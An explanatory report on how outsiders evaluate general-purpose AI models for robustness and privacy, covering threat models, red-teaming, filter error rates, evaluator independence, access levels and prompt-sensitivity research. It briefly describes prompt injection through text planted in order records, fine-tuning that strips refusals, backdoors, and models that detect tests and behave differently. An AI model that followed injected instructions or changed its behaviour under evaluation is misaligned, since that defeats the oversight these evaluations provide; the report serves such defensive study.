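# Independent evaluation of general-purpose AI models for robustness and privacy

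## What are general-purpose models tested for, and in what ways?

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and software makers can build them into many products. Large language models, which read and write text, are the best-known kind; others work with images, sound or video. In an independent evaluation, people who do not depend on a model's developer test the model and reach their own conclusions. Among other properties, they test robustness (whether the model keeps behaving as intended when its input changes or somebody tries to make it fail) and privacy (whether it reveals personal information or pieces of the data it learned from).

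Robustness and privacy matter beyond any single chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in all the products that use it.

### The model and the product built on it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however it reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. This definition is imprecise, so the Commission has added a rule of thumb, given in its *General FAQ*: a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations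 (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's news report *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one exception from the Commission's guidelines: a model that passes the threshold but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold, is a systemic-risk model, to which extra duties apply because of its high-impact capabilities.

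Most people cannot use a model until it is built into a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. The model and the product often come from different companies. For example, a shop can put its own name on a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model.

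When a chatbot declines to answer, the user sees the same polite refusal whether it comes from the model's own training or from a guardrail. In training, developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and they also construct inputs designed to make the model fail and then train it to handle them. A guardrail is a separate component, such as a content filter, that checks what goes into the model or what comes out and blocks some of it.

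A tester needs to know whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a guardrail added around it. Refusals learned in training carry over to every product that uses the model, although further training can weaken them. A guardrail protects only the products that include it, so someone who runs the model on its own doesn't get that protection. A test of a finished chatbot measures the training and any guardrails together, so a good result does not show that the model alone would have refused.

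The law and the testing literature do not always cover the same thing. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use, while its rules for AI systems depend on the context of use. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the deployable system, with its prompts, tools and guardrails. Sometimes a score measures neither the model nor the system. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for judging AI deployments against the AI Act, which was tried on four openly downloadable models. All four received the same privacy score because that part of the tool scans a collection of 230 synthetic banking documents and does not test the model. Scanning the documents is reasonable, but a reader who saw "privacy" in a table of models could easily think the score described the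 models.

### Two senses of robustness

"Robustness" has two meanings. The first is that a model performs consistently when nobody is trying to trick it, even if people reword a question, misspell it, ask it twice, or bring material a little unlike anything in the training data. Raza and colleagues use the word this way and count resistance to attack under safety. The second is that a model withstands someone who is looking for an input that makes it fail. Bengio and colleagues include both meanings, defining robustness as safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to cause harm. Two evaluations can therefore score the same model very differently on robustness without contradicting each other.

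The two senses also need to be measured differently. Suppose one rewording in 200 flips a model from a right answer to a wrong one. For ordinary users that is an error rate of half a per cent, and an average describes it well. An attacker who finds that rewording can use it repeatedly, so the average hardly matters. The two cases differ in whether someone is searching for failures, but the inputs may look alike. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request.

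Both senses also apply to models that handle images and sound. Raza and colleagues specify tests of image input with noise, blur and compression at three levels of severity, as well as misleading text placed inside the image. For speech, the everyday equivalent would be an unfamiliar accent or a bad phone line. But most methods for testing robustness and privacy were designed for text, and some are less precise when applied to other kinds of data. For example, a program can immediately check whether a model has repeated a paragraph word for word, but deciding whether a generated image copies a training image requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off that someone has to choose.

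### Three senses of privacy

Models memorise some of their training text, meaning they store it closely enough to reproduce or recognise it. *Extraction* tests try to make a model repeat this text. According to the short survey of earlier work in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed that queries alone can extract verbatim training sequences, some containing personal information. *Membership inference* tests try only to determine whether a given record was in the training data.

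Models are tested for **mishandling personal information in use**, which means passing it to the wrong person. The information comes from the conversation, a document the product has fetched, or the product's memory of earlier chats, rather than from the training data. Who the wrong person is depends on the setting. For example, it is appropriate to include a customer's home address in a message to a courier, but not in a reply to another customer. Many researchers build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which treats privacy as a flow of information that fits the norms of its context. Testers who use this theory have to decide what the norms are before they can score a model's responses.

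**Personal facts guessed from harmless clues.** A user can give a model someone's writing and ask it to estimate the author's age, location or occupation. A model can also leave clues to personal facts in its own messages. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant's message never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator can infer it from the requests for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

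Huang and colleagues compared how often models state a user's sensitive attribute with how often it can be guessed from their replies. They gave five current models an invented user's memory, which included records of one sensitive attribute, and had each model answer routine requests. A second language model then read only the request and the reply, and made three guesses at the attribute. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model still guessed it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively, after a correction for lucky guesses. A test that only searched replies for a word such as "diabetes" would have missed this difference. Because the users were synthetic and a language model made the guesses, these percentages are a poor guide to how often a person would infer a real user's attribute.

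The same experiment shows how much a privacy result can depend on the instructions that a product maker would write for the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash named the attribute outright in 34.0% of cases under a general instruction to personalise its help, and in 2.9% under the privacy instruction, with nothing else changed.

Privacy research has focused mostly on training data. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks by AI agents, guessing personal details from clues, and gathering scattered public facts about a person. They argue that the most pressing harms are in this smaller group. Whether or not they are right, tests for memorisation have had far more scrutiny than tests for the other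 risks.

### The threat model

Evaluators can judge whether a model is secure only against a specified threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend.

Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant runs on a general-purpose model and can search the order database. The shop worries that one customer might get another's address. The attacker is anyone with an account, and the goal is a particular person's address. Access is limited to the chat window, so the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings or change the shop's instructions to it. The effort is an evening, say 100 messages. The assistant fails if the person's address appears in a reply within 100 messages. With failure defined this way, two testers working separately can get comparable results.

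The test is different if the attacker cannot chat with the assistant but can put text into an order record that the assistant will read later. It then tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. In this case, the person chatting with the assistant is an honest customer and quite possibly the victim.

Some tests need no attacker at all, and it still helps to write down who is on the other side. Huang and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" recipient, who sets no traps but draws conclusions from what arrives. For the shop's assistant, the possibilities look like this:

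| Property | Who is on the other side | What a tester would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | An honest customer | Does the answer about a late refund stay the same when the question is misspelt, curt or in another language? |
| Resistance to direct attack | A customer who wants someone else's address | Does the address appear within 100 messages? |
| Resistance to prompt injection | An outsider who can put text into an order record | Does the assistant act on that text instead of the customer's request? |
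| Training data | A customer with the chat window | Does the assistant repeat text from its training, such as old support conversations? |
| Handling in use | An honest courier | Does the delivery message contain more than the courier needs? |
| Guessing from clues | A curious courier | Can the courier tell from the message that the customer is ill or pregnant? |

The second row again shows that the result depends on what is tested. The shop could set up the database so that a lookup returns only the orders of the customer who has logged in. Every trick might then work on the model without leaking another customer's address, because the model would never have received one. A tester who examined the model alone, with a mock database and no such restriction, would correctly report a serious weakness, and a tester who examined the whole system would correctly report no leak.

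### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. For the shop, it might be 500 customer messages, each with a rule for what counts as an acceptable reply, which the shop runs again whenever the model changes. Because the test stays the same, scores are comparable across models and over time. But a fixed test can become less informative over time. Bengio and colleagues list several ways this happens: the questions end up in training data, the leading models all score near the maximum, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A benchmark also cannot catch a failure that its makers did not think of.

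Red-teaming is an open search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail. The shop's red team might get two weeks to try anything within the threat model, adapting each attempt to the last reply. This can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether the results are reproducible, and they warn that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low. If a red team finds twelve successful attacks, this shows that the model can fail in those ways but doesn't provide an estimate of how often it will.

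An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to a stated standard, policy or procedure, so it can be no more demanding than those requirements. The shop's auditor might read the benchmark scores and the red team's report, but would also check that the database permissions match the shop's written policy and that someone acted on the failures.

Developers run all of these tests themselves, but Raza and colleagues treat self-evaluation as a potential conflict of interest, and Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. EU law now requires the providers of systemic-risk models (the companies that develop them and place them on the market) to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting that requirement, also calls for outside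 evaluators.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Many tests come down to sorting cases into two piles. A content filter sorts messages into attacks and ordinary requests; a membership inference test sorts records into those that were in the training data and those that were not. Suppose the shop puts a filter in front of its assistant and tries it on 1,000 messages whose nature it already knows. The counts are invented:

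| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary message | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Judging a filter takes both rates, because a filter that blocks everything has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%. When the two rates are equal, the test does no better than flagging at random. Most filters produce a score and flag whatever is above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers.

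The shop can't work out from these two rates alone how far to trust a single alarm, because that also depends on how common attacks are. In the trial, two-thirds of the flagged messages (90 of 135) were attacks. Suppose that in live service only 100 messages in 100,000 are attacks. At the same rates, the filter would catch 90 of them but also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary messages, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

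## Who counts as an independent evaluator, and what access do they need?

The shop could work out its filter's error rates because it owned the filter and already knew which messages were attacks. An outsider testing a general-purpose model usually has neither advantage. The provider decides whether the tester gets access before release, which version of the model they can test, for how long, and often what they may publish afterwards. A tester who fears losing that access may soften a finding. Testers who don't depend on the provider for access avoid this pressure, but they may see too little of the model to find anything.

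### Money, management, operations and publication

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with systemic-risk models, defines "independent external" as describing a person or organisation that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider or its associated companies and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

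Financial dependence is a matter of degree. A testing firm with a single client risks more by displeasing that client than a firm with forty clients risks by displeasing one of them. Some evaluators refuse fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and tokens (the units of text by which providers meter the use of a model). Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, according to a late-2025 comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

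Management dependence is easy to recognise when the provider owns the testing firm or appoints its directors, but harder when the provider approves individual testers. The research nonprofit Transluce, which is about to begin an assessment at OpenAI, had to let OpenAI approve each member of its team. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The Code calls for background checks on people who could access an unreleased model's parameters, so some screening is compatible with independence. But a provider that used the same power to exclude a known critic would be exercising the control that the definition rules out.

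Operational dependence is the hardest kind to avoid. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the provider to grant access to the next model, and so has a reason to stay on good terms. Experts quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, also object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

The Code's definition covers how evaluators reach conclusions and make recommendations but does not mention publishing them. An evaluator could therefore meet the definition while reporting only to the provider. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testers at Google DeepMind chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. OpenAI let evaluators publish tests of a released model without permission but required approval to publish anything they had learned before release.

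A provider can also control an evaluation by delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. A short delay protects users when an evaluator discovers a new way past a filter, but without a deadline, a provider could use the rule to put off an embarrassing report indefinitely.

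### What the Code tells providers to supply

Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having outside evaluators assess their systemic-risk models, in addition to doing their own evaluations. The outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience evaluating models, and sound information security. Those who will see trade secrets must agree to protect them. Appendix 3.4, which also covers in-house teams, gives examples of suitable backgrounds: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of an established evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

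The same appendix says a provider should give the team the model's written reasoning and internal data, including activations (the numbers that pass through the network), gradients (which show how a small change in one place would alter the result) and logits (raw scores for each possible next piece of text). The team should also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, which may be a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The team also needs information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and past results. The words "as appropriate" qualify much of this list, so a provider can dispute many of the items.

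The Code is more concrete about time. It gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", although *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a minimum. Evaluators have often had less time. The paper reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to information collected by the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access evaluators had before release was between two and three weeks at OpenAI, between three and five at Google DeepMind, and more than five at xAI. xAI's figure is hard to check because the company did not name its evaluators.

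Providers also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without express permission. Otherwise, a provider could train the model on test questions stored on its servers, and the next evaluation would measure how well the model had learned the test. When the institute made its comparison, Google DeepMind kept no such records unless the parties agreed to share them. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible, whereas the Code makes it the default.

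A provider can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the provider has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This second exemption could matter in practice, since *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the supply of capable assessors as small.

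All of these commitments concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. They give no access to a researcher who wants to test an ordinary model for leaked phone numbers.

### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

With *black-box* access, a tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. That is enough for a good deal of robustness testing, such as rewording questions, counting the changed answers and trying out attacks. If the provider also lets the tester switch off filters or use a helpful-only version, the tester can repeat an attack with and without each safeguard to see which one stopped it. The model's written reasoning can help the tester tell a refusal from inability. But sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill.

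Queries are also enough to test privacy when the reply itself is harmful, such as when an assistant reveals a customer's address. They are less useful for detecting copied training data, because a tester can get a model to continue a text but can recognise a copied passage only by finding the original.

**Output probabilities.** A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a phone number takes ten tokens and, after a certain person's name, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.4. The probability of the full number is then 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. A tester who enters the name 1,000 times and reads only the replies has a 90% chance of never seeing the number, but one who already knows the number and can see the probabilities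 can calculate the risk directly. Many membership inference tests also start from these probabilities, because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to other text.

Access to probabilities also makes robustness tests more sensitive. If a rewording cuts the probability of the right one-word answer from 0.99 to 0.55, most sampled replies will still be right, and an evaluator who samples only a handful could easily miss the change. With the probabilities, the evaluator can see the drop and that a slightly larger one would make most replies wrong.

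A tester with **fine-tuning access** can train the model further on chosen examples. This shows how much extra training it takes to remove the model's refusals, which matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. It can also bring out behaviour and memorised text that safety training had only suppressed. To test privacy, the tester can add invented records to the fine-tuning data and check how readily the model reproduces them. This measures what the model memorises during fine-tuning, which may differ from what it retained from its original training.

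A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. With full (*white-box*) access to them, a tester can use gradients to find which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. The tester can also directly alter activations, the values the model computes while processing an input, and may find behaviour that no prompt had brought out. An attacker with only a chat window cannot do this, so failures found this way are better evidence of what the model can do than of what users will encounter. To assess privacy, a tester can check whether the activations encode a fact, such as a user's illness, that does not appear in the reply.

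**Training data.** For privacy testing, access to the training data is often more useful than access to the weights, which contain no list of the records used in training. A tester who can draw a random sample of training passages can give the model the start of each and measure what share of them it continues exactly. With records known to be in the data and comparable ones known not to be, the tester can also measure the true and false positive rates of a membership test. Without the data, testers have to guess which of the membership test's answers were correct. Robustness testers can use the data to check whether their benchmark questions were in the training set.

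### Levels of access, and the case against them

The argument that queries are not enough goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues, who published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in 2024. They argued that black-box methods are unreliable for finding ways past safeguards, and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Auditors who can look inside a model have many more methods to choose from. They also wanted auditors to see what lies around the model, such as documentation and data. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, turned the argument into three levels:

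| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; written reasoning | System prompt, training topics, outline and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and filter responses | Also settings used in deployment and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
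| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than either. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for providers. They acknowledge that they have less evidence for AL3. White-box testing has proved useful on openly downloadable models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

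The access levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a privacy tester would probably arrange them differently. Detailed information about training data is available only at AL3, along with gradients, which many privacy tests don't need. A tester with ordinary query access and a searchable copy of the training data could learn more about memorisation than one with full access to the weights but no data.

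Providers object mainly that access leaks secrets. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker who stole them, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Evaluation also takes staff time for supervision and may delay releases, and a model can change so much in four weeks that customers receive something different from what the evaluators tested.

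Charnock and colleagues reply that a provider can offer many internal measurements through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Other industries already use expiring accounts, access limited to what a task requires, logs of everything a visitor opened, and on-site reading rooms. A liaison and agreed protocols would save staff time. These measures protect files well but do less to stop people from sharing what they remember, so companies rely on contracts for that. The Indian Express reports that existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The information a company most wants to protect may also be what a reader needs to judge a risk, so a contract meant to prevent leaks can also keep that information out of the published evaluation.

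Training data and customer conversations may contain real people's details, so showing them to an outside privacy tester can itself disclose personal information. Controlled queries, in which the tester submits a record and learns only whether the dataset contains it, would reduce this exposure, though even a yes or no can reveal something about a person.

### Scoring evaluators

Providers pick their own evaluators, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, plans to use scores to judge those choices. The proposed system would rate evaluators on qualification and independence, with separate attention to financial and management ties. The AI Office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop on 21 October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified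 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants asked for clarifications, and the AI Office says its views may change.

Independence is better measured with a score than a yes or no, because many evaluators accept free computing power or let the provider vet their staff. But according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose AI models, so some of those who commented on the criteria may later be scored under them.

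### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded* evaluation, outside evaluators work within the provider for an extended period, with the kind of access an employee has to its models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office gave this definition on 27 November 2026 in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027. The call asks who should grade embedded evaluators, on what grounds and for how long a provider may hold back a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. Two companies had written their own answers to these questions by then.

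Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). To limit leaks, the team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. METR's access is the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

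OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has its own terms. Apollo's appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
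| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods, with relevant code and data | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold items for security, trade secrets or technical reasons | OpenAI decides on each further request |
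| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Editorial control, but redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Under unusual terms, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will likewise disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's report without redactions. Readers can therefore learn that information is missing, but not what it is.

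OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work at OpenAI is narrower in scope than METR had proposed. Transluce rejects the label "employee-like" for its access, so its pilot would not meet the AI Office's definition.

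Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. The Frontier Model Forum separates assessors who check a developer's claims from those who add expertise or capacity, and Goodfire seems to be mostly the second kind.

On paper, METR has the stronger position at Anthropic. But most of these assessments test whether models deceive or escape control, and they would need different terms to evaluate privacy. Anthropic excludes customer data from METR's access, which protects customers but also prevents METR from checking how Claude handles their real conversations.

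### Government testers

Most questions about fees and ownership don't apply to government testers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, as well as its safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. These testers have sometimes had more access than private evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the companies' safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the filters' scores.

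The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, so it still needs the provider's consent to test a model before release. By contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A state tester can be independent of the company and still be subject to political interests. Governments have their own reasons to keep results quiet, such as national security, and some providers answer to them in other ways. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, worked with an academy that belongs to the ministry in charge of its industry.

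### Researchers whom nobody invited

Anyone can examine an openly downloadable model without asking the developer. For example, METR lists its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". Evaluators who download the weights can make nearly every internal measurement in the table of access levels, but they usually don't get the training data.

An uninvited researcher studying a closed model must open an ordinary account and accept the provider's terms, which commonly forbid trying to bypass safeguards. The provider can close the account halfway through a study or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear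 how far either law applies to someone who types hostile prompts into a chatbot, and that uncertainty alone can deter researchers.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 position paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that providers make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical commitment not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers beforehand, or a provider could give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals. Attackers might pose as researchers, a risk that outside vetting would partly address. The promise not to sue would also cover only conduct that followed the rules, so a provider could still sue someone who used a discovered weakness to do harm.

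A provider's promise binds only the provider, which matters particularly in privacy research. A successful extraction test may leave a stranger's address or medical history on the researcher's computer, and data-protection law can then apply to the researcher, whatever the provider has agreed to.

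## Does a model give the same answer when the question is put differently?

Testers can check how consistent a model is when nobody is trying to trick it by varying questions in ways that should not change the answer. They may reword a question, change its layout, reorder the answer options, add typing errors or irrelevant text, or translate it. They may also send exactly the same prompt several times, because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers can differ between runs.

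Rewording can change a question's meaning, so testers check the reworded versions first. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts, with instructions to keep every number, object and option. Two judges then checked the rewrites, and the researchers dropped the 23 that did not get a valid pass from both.

### Four ways to score the same answers

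Suppose a tester puts ten questions to a model in five wordings each, and 45 of the 50 answers are right. The *mean accuracy* across wordings is 90%. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right in every wording. *Spread* is the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst. *Consistency* is how often answers to the same question agree, whether or not they are right. Here it is measured as the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. Five wordings make ten pairs per question.

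The other measures depend on where the five wrong answers fall:

| | Where the wrong answers fall | Mean | Worst case | Spread | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | One question, with the same mistake in all five wordings | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 100% |
| Model B | Five questions, each failing in a different wording | 90% | 50% | 0 points | 80% |
| Model C | Five questions, all failing in the same wording | 90% | 50% | 50 points | 80% |

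For half the questions, Model B gives a wrong answer in at least one wording. Its mean and spread still look good because it scores 90% in every wording.

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds wordings. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of producing a wrong answer, worst-case accuracy would be about 90% with five wordings and 36% with fifty. The figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of wordings. Worst-case accuracy also depends on how the tester chose them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers mostly create paraphrases that keep the meaning and vary the language, without looking for the ones that expose failures.

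*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, which makes consistency easy to confuse with accuracy. A model that learns more facts will therefore become more consistent overall, even if it is no more consistent when it doesn't know the answer. To separate the two effects, the paper sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. The pairs with no right answer are the most informative, because two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one.

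### Layout and rigid scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that a prompt's layout alone could change a model's score. They varied details such as whether a label like "Passage" was in capitals and whether a colon or a line break followed it. Over 53 tasks with ten random layouts each, the median spread in scores was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested separately, had a median spread of 6.4 points. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one layout, the lower-scoring model led by at least two points in another about 14% of the time.

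Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. Many benchmarks look for the answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of grading a full reply. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the replies instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

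Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing probabilities, so the criticism applies to their work, although Hua and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 tests. But Hua and colleagues' own human grading shows that some sensitivity remains. Only 73% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. They behaved rather like Model B, whose average score stayed steady while its individual answers changed. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is reasonable for ranking models but less so for someone who asks a question once.

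Scoring errors are still common. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked small open models to reason before answering, but the scorer read only the first character of each reply. Apparent accuracy dropped by 72–88%, and searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the loss. Even without that prompt, accuracy on a sentiment task varied across prompts by 2.8 to over 90 points, depending on the model. The model with the largest spread was trained to reason at length, so scoring errors may explain part of that spread too. Larger models were not reliably more consistent across prompts.

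### Current models

On multiple-choice questions, the wording of the prompt now makes little difference to the leading models' average scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt just asked the question, another cast the model as an expert instructor, and a third limited the answer to a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and shuffling the answer options lowered its score by 0.1 points. Answers varied more across repeated runs, and GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five on 92.8% of questions. Taking its most common answer corrected 18 of its roughly 28 first-run mistakes, so most of those mistakes were not deterministic, although Ku describes the leading models' errors that way.

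Prompt format can still cause large errors in a recent model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a legal classification task in which about half the correct answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt.

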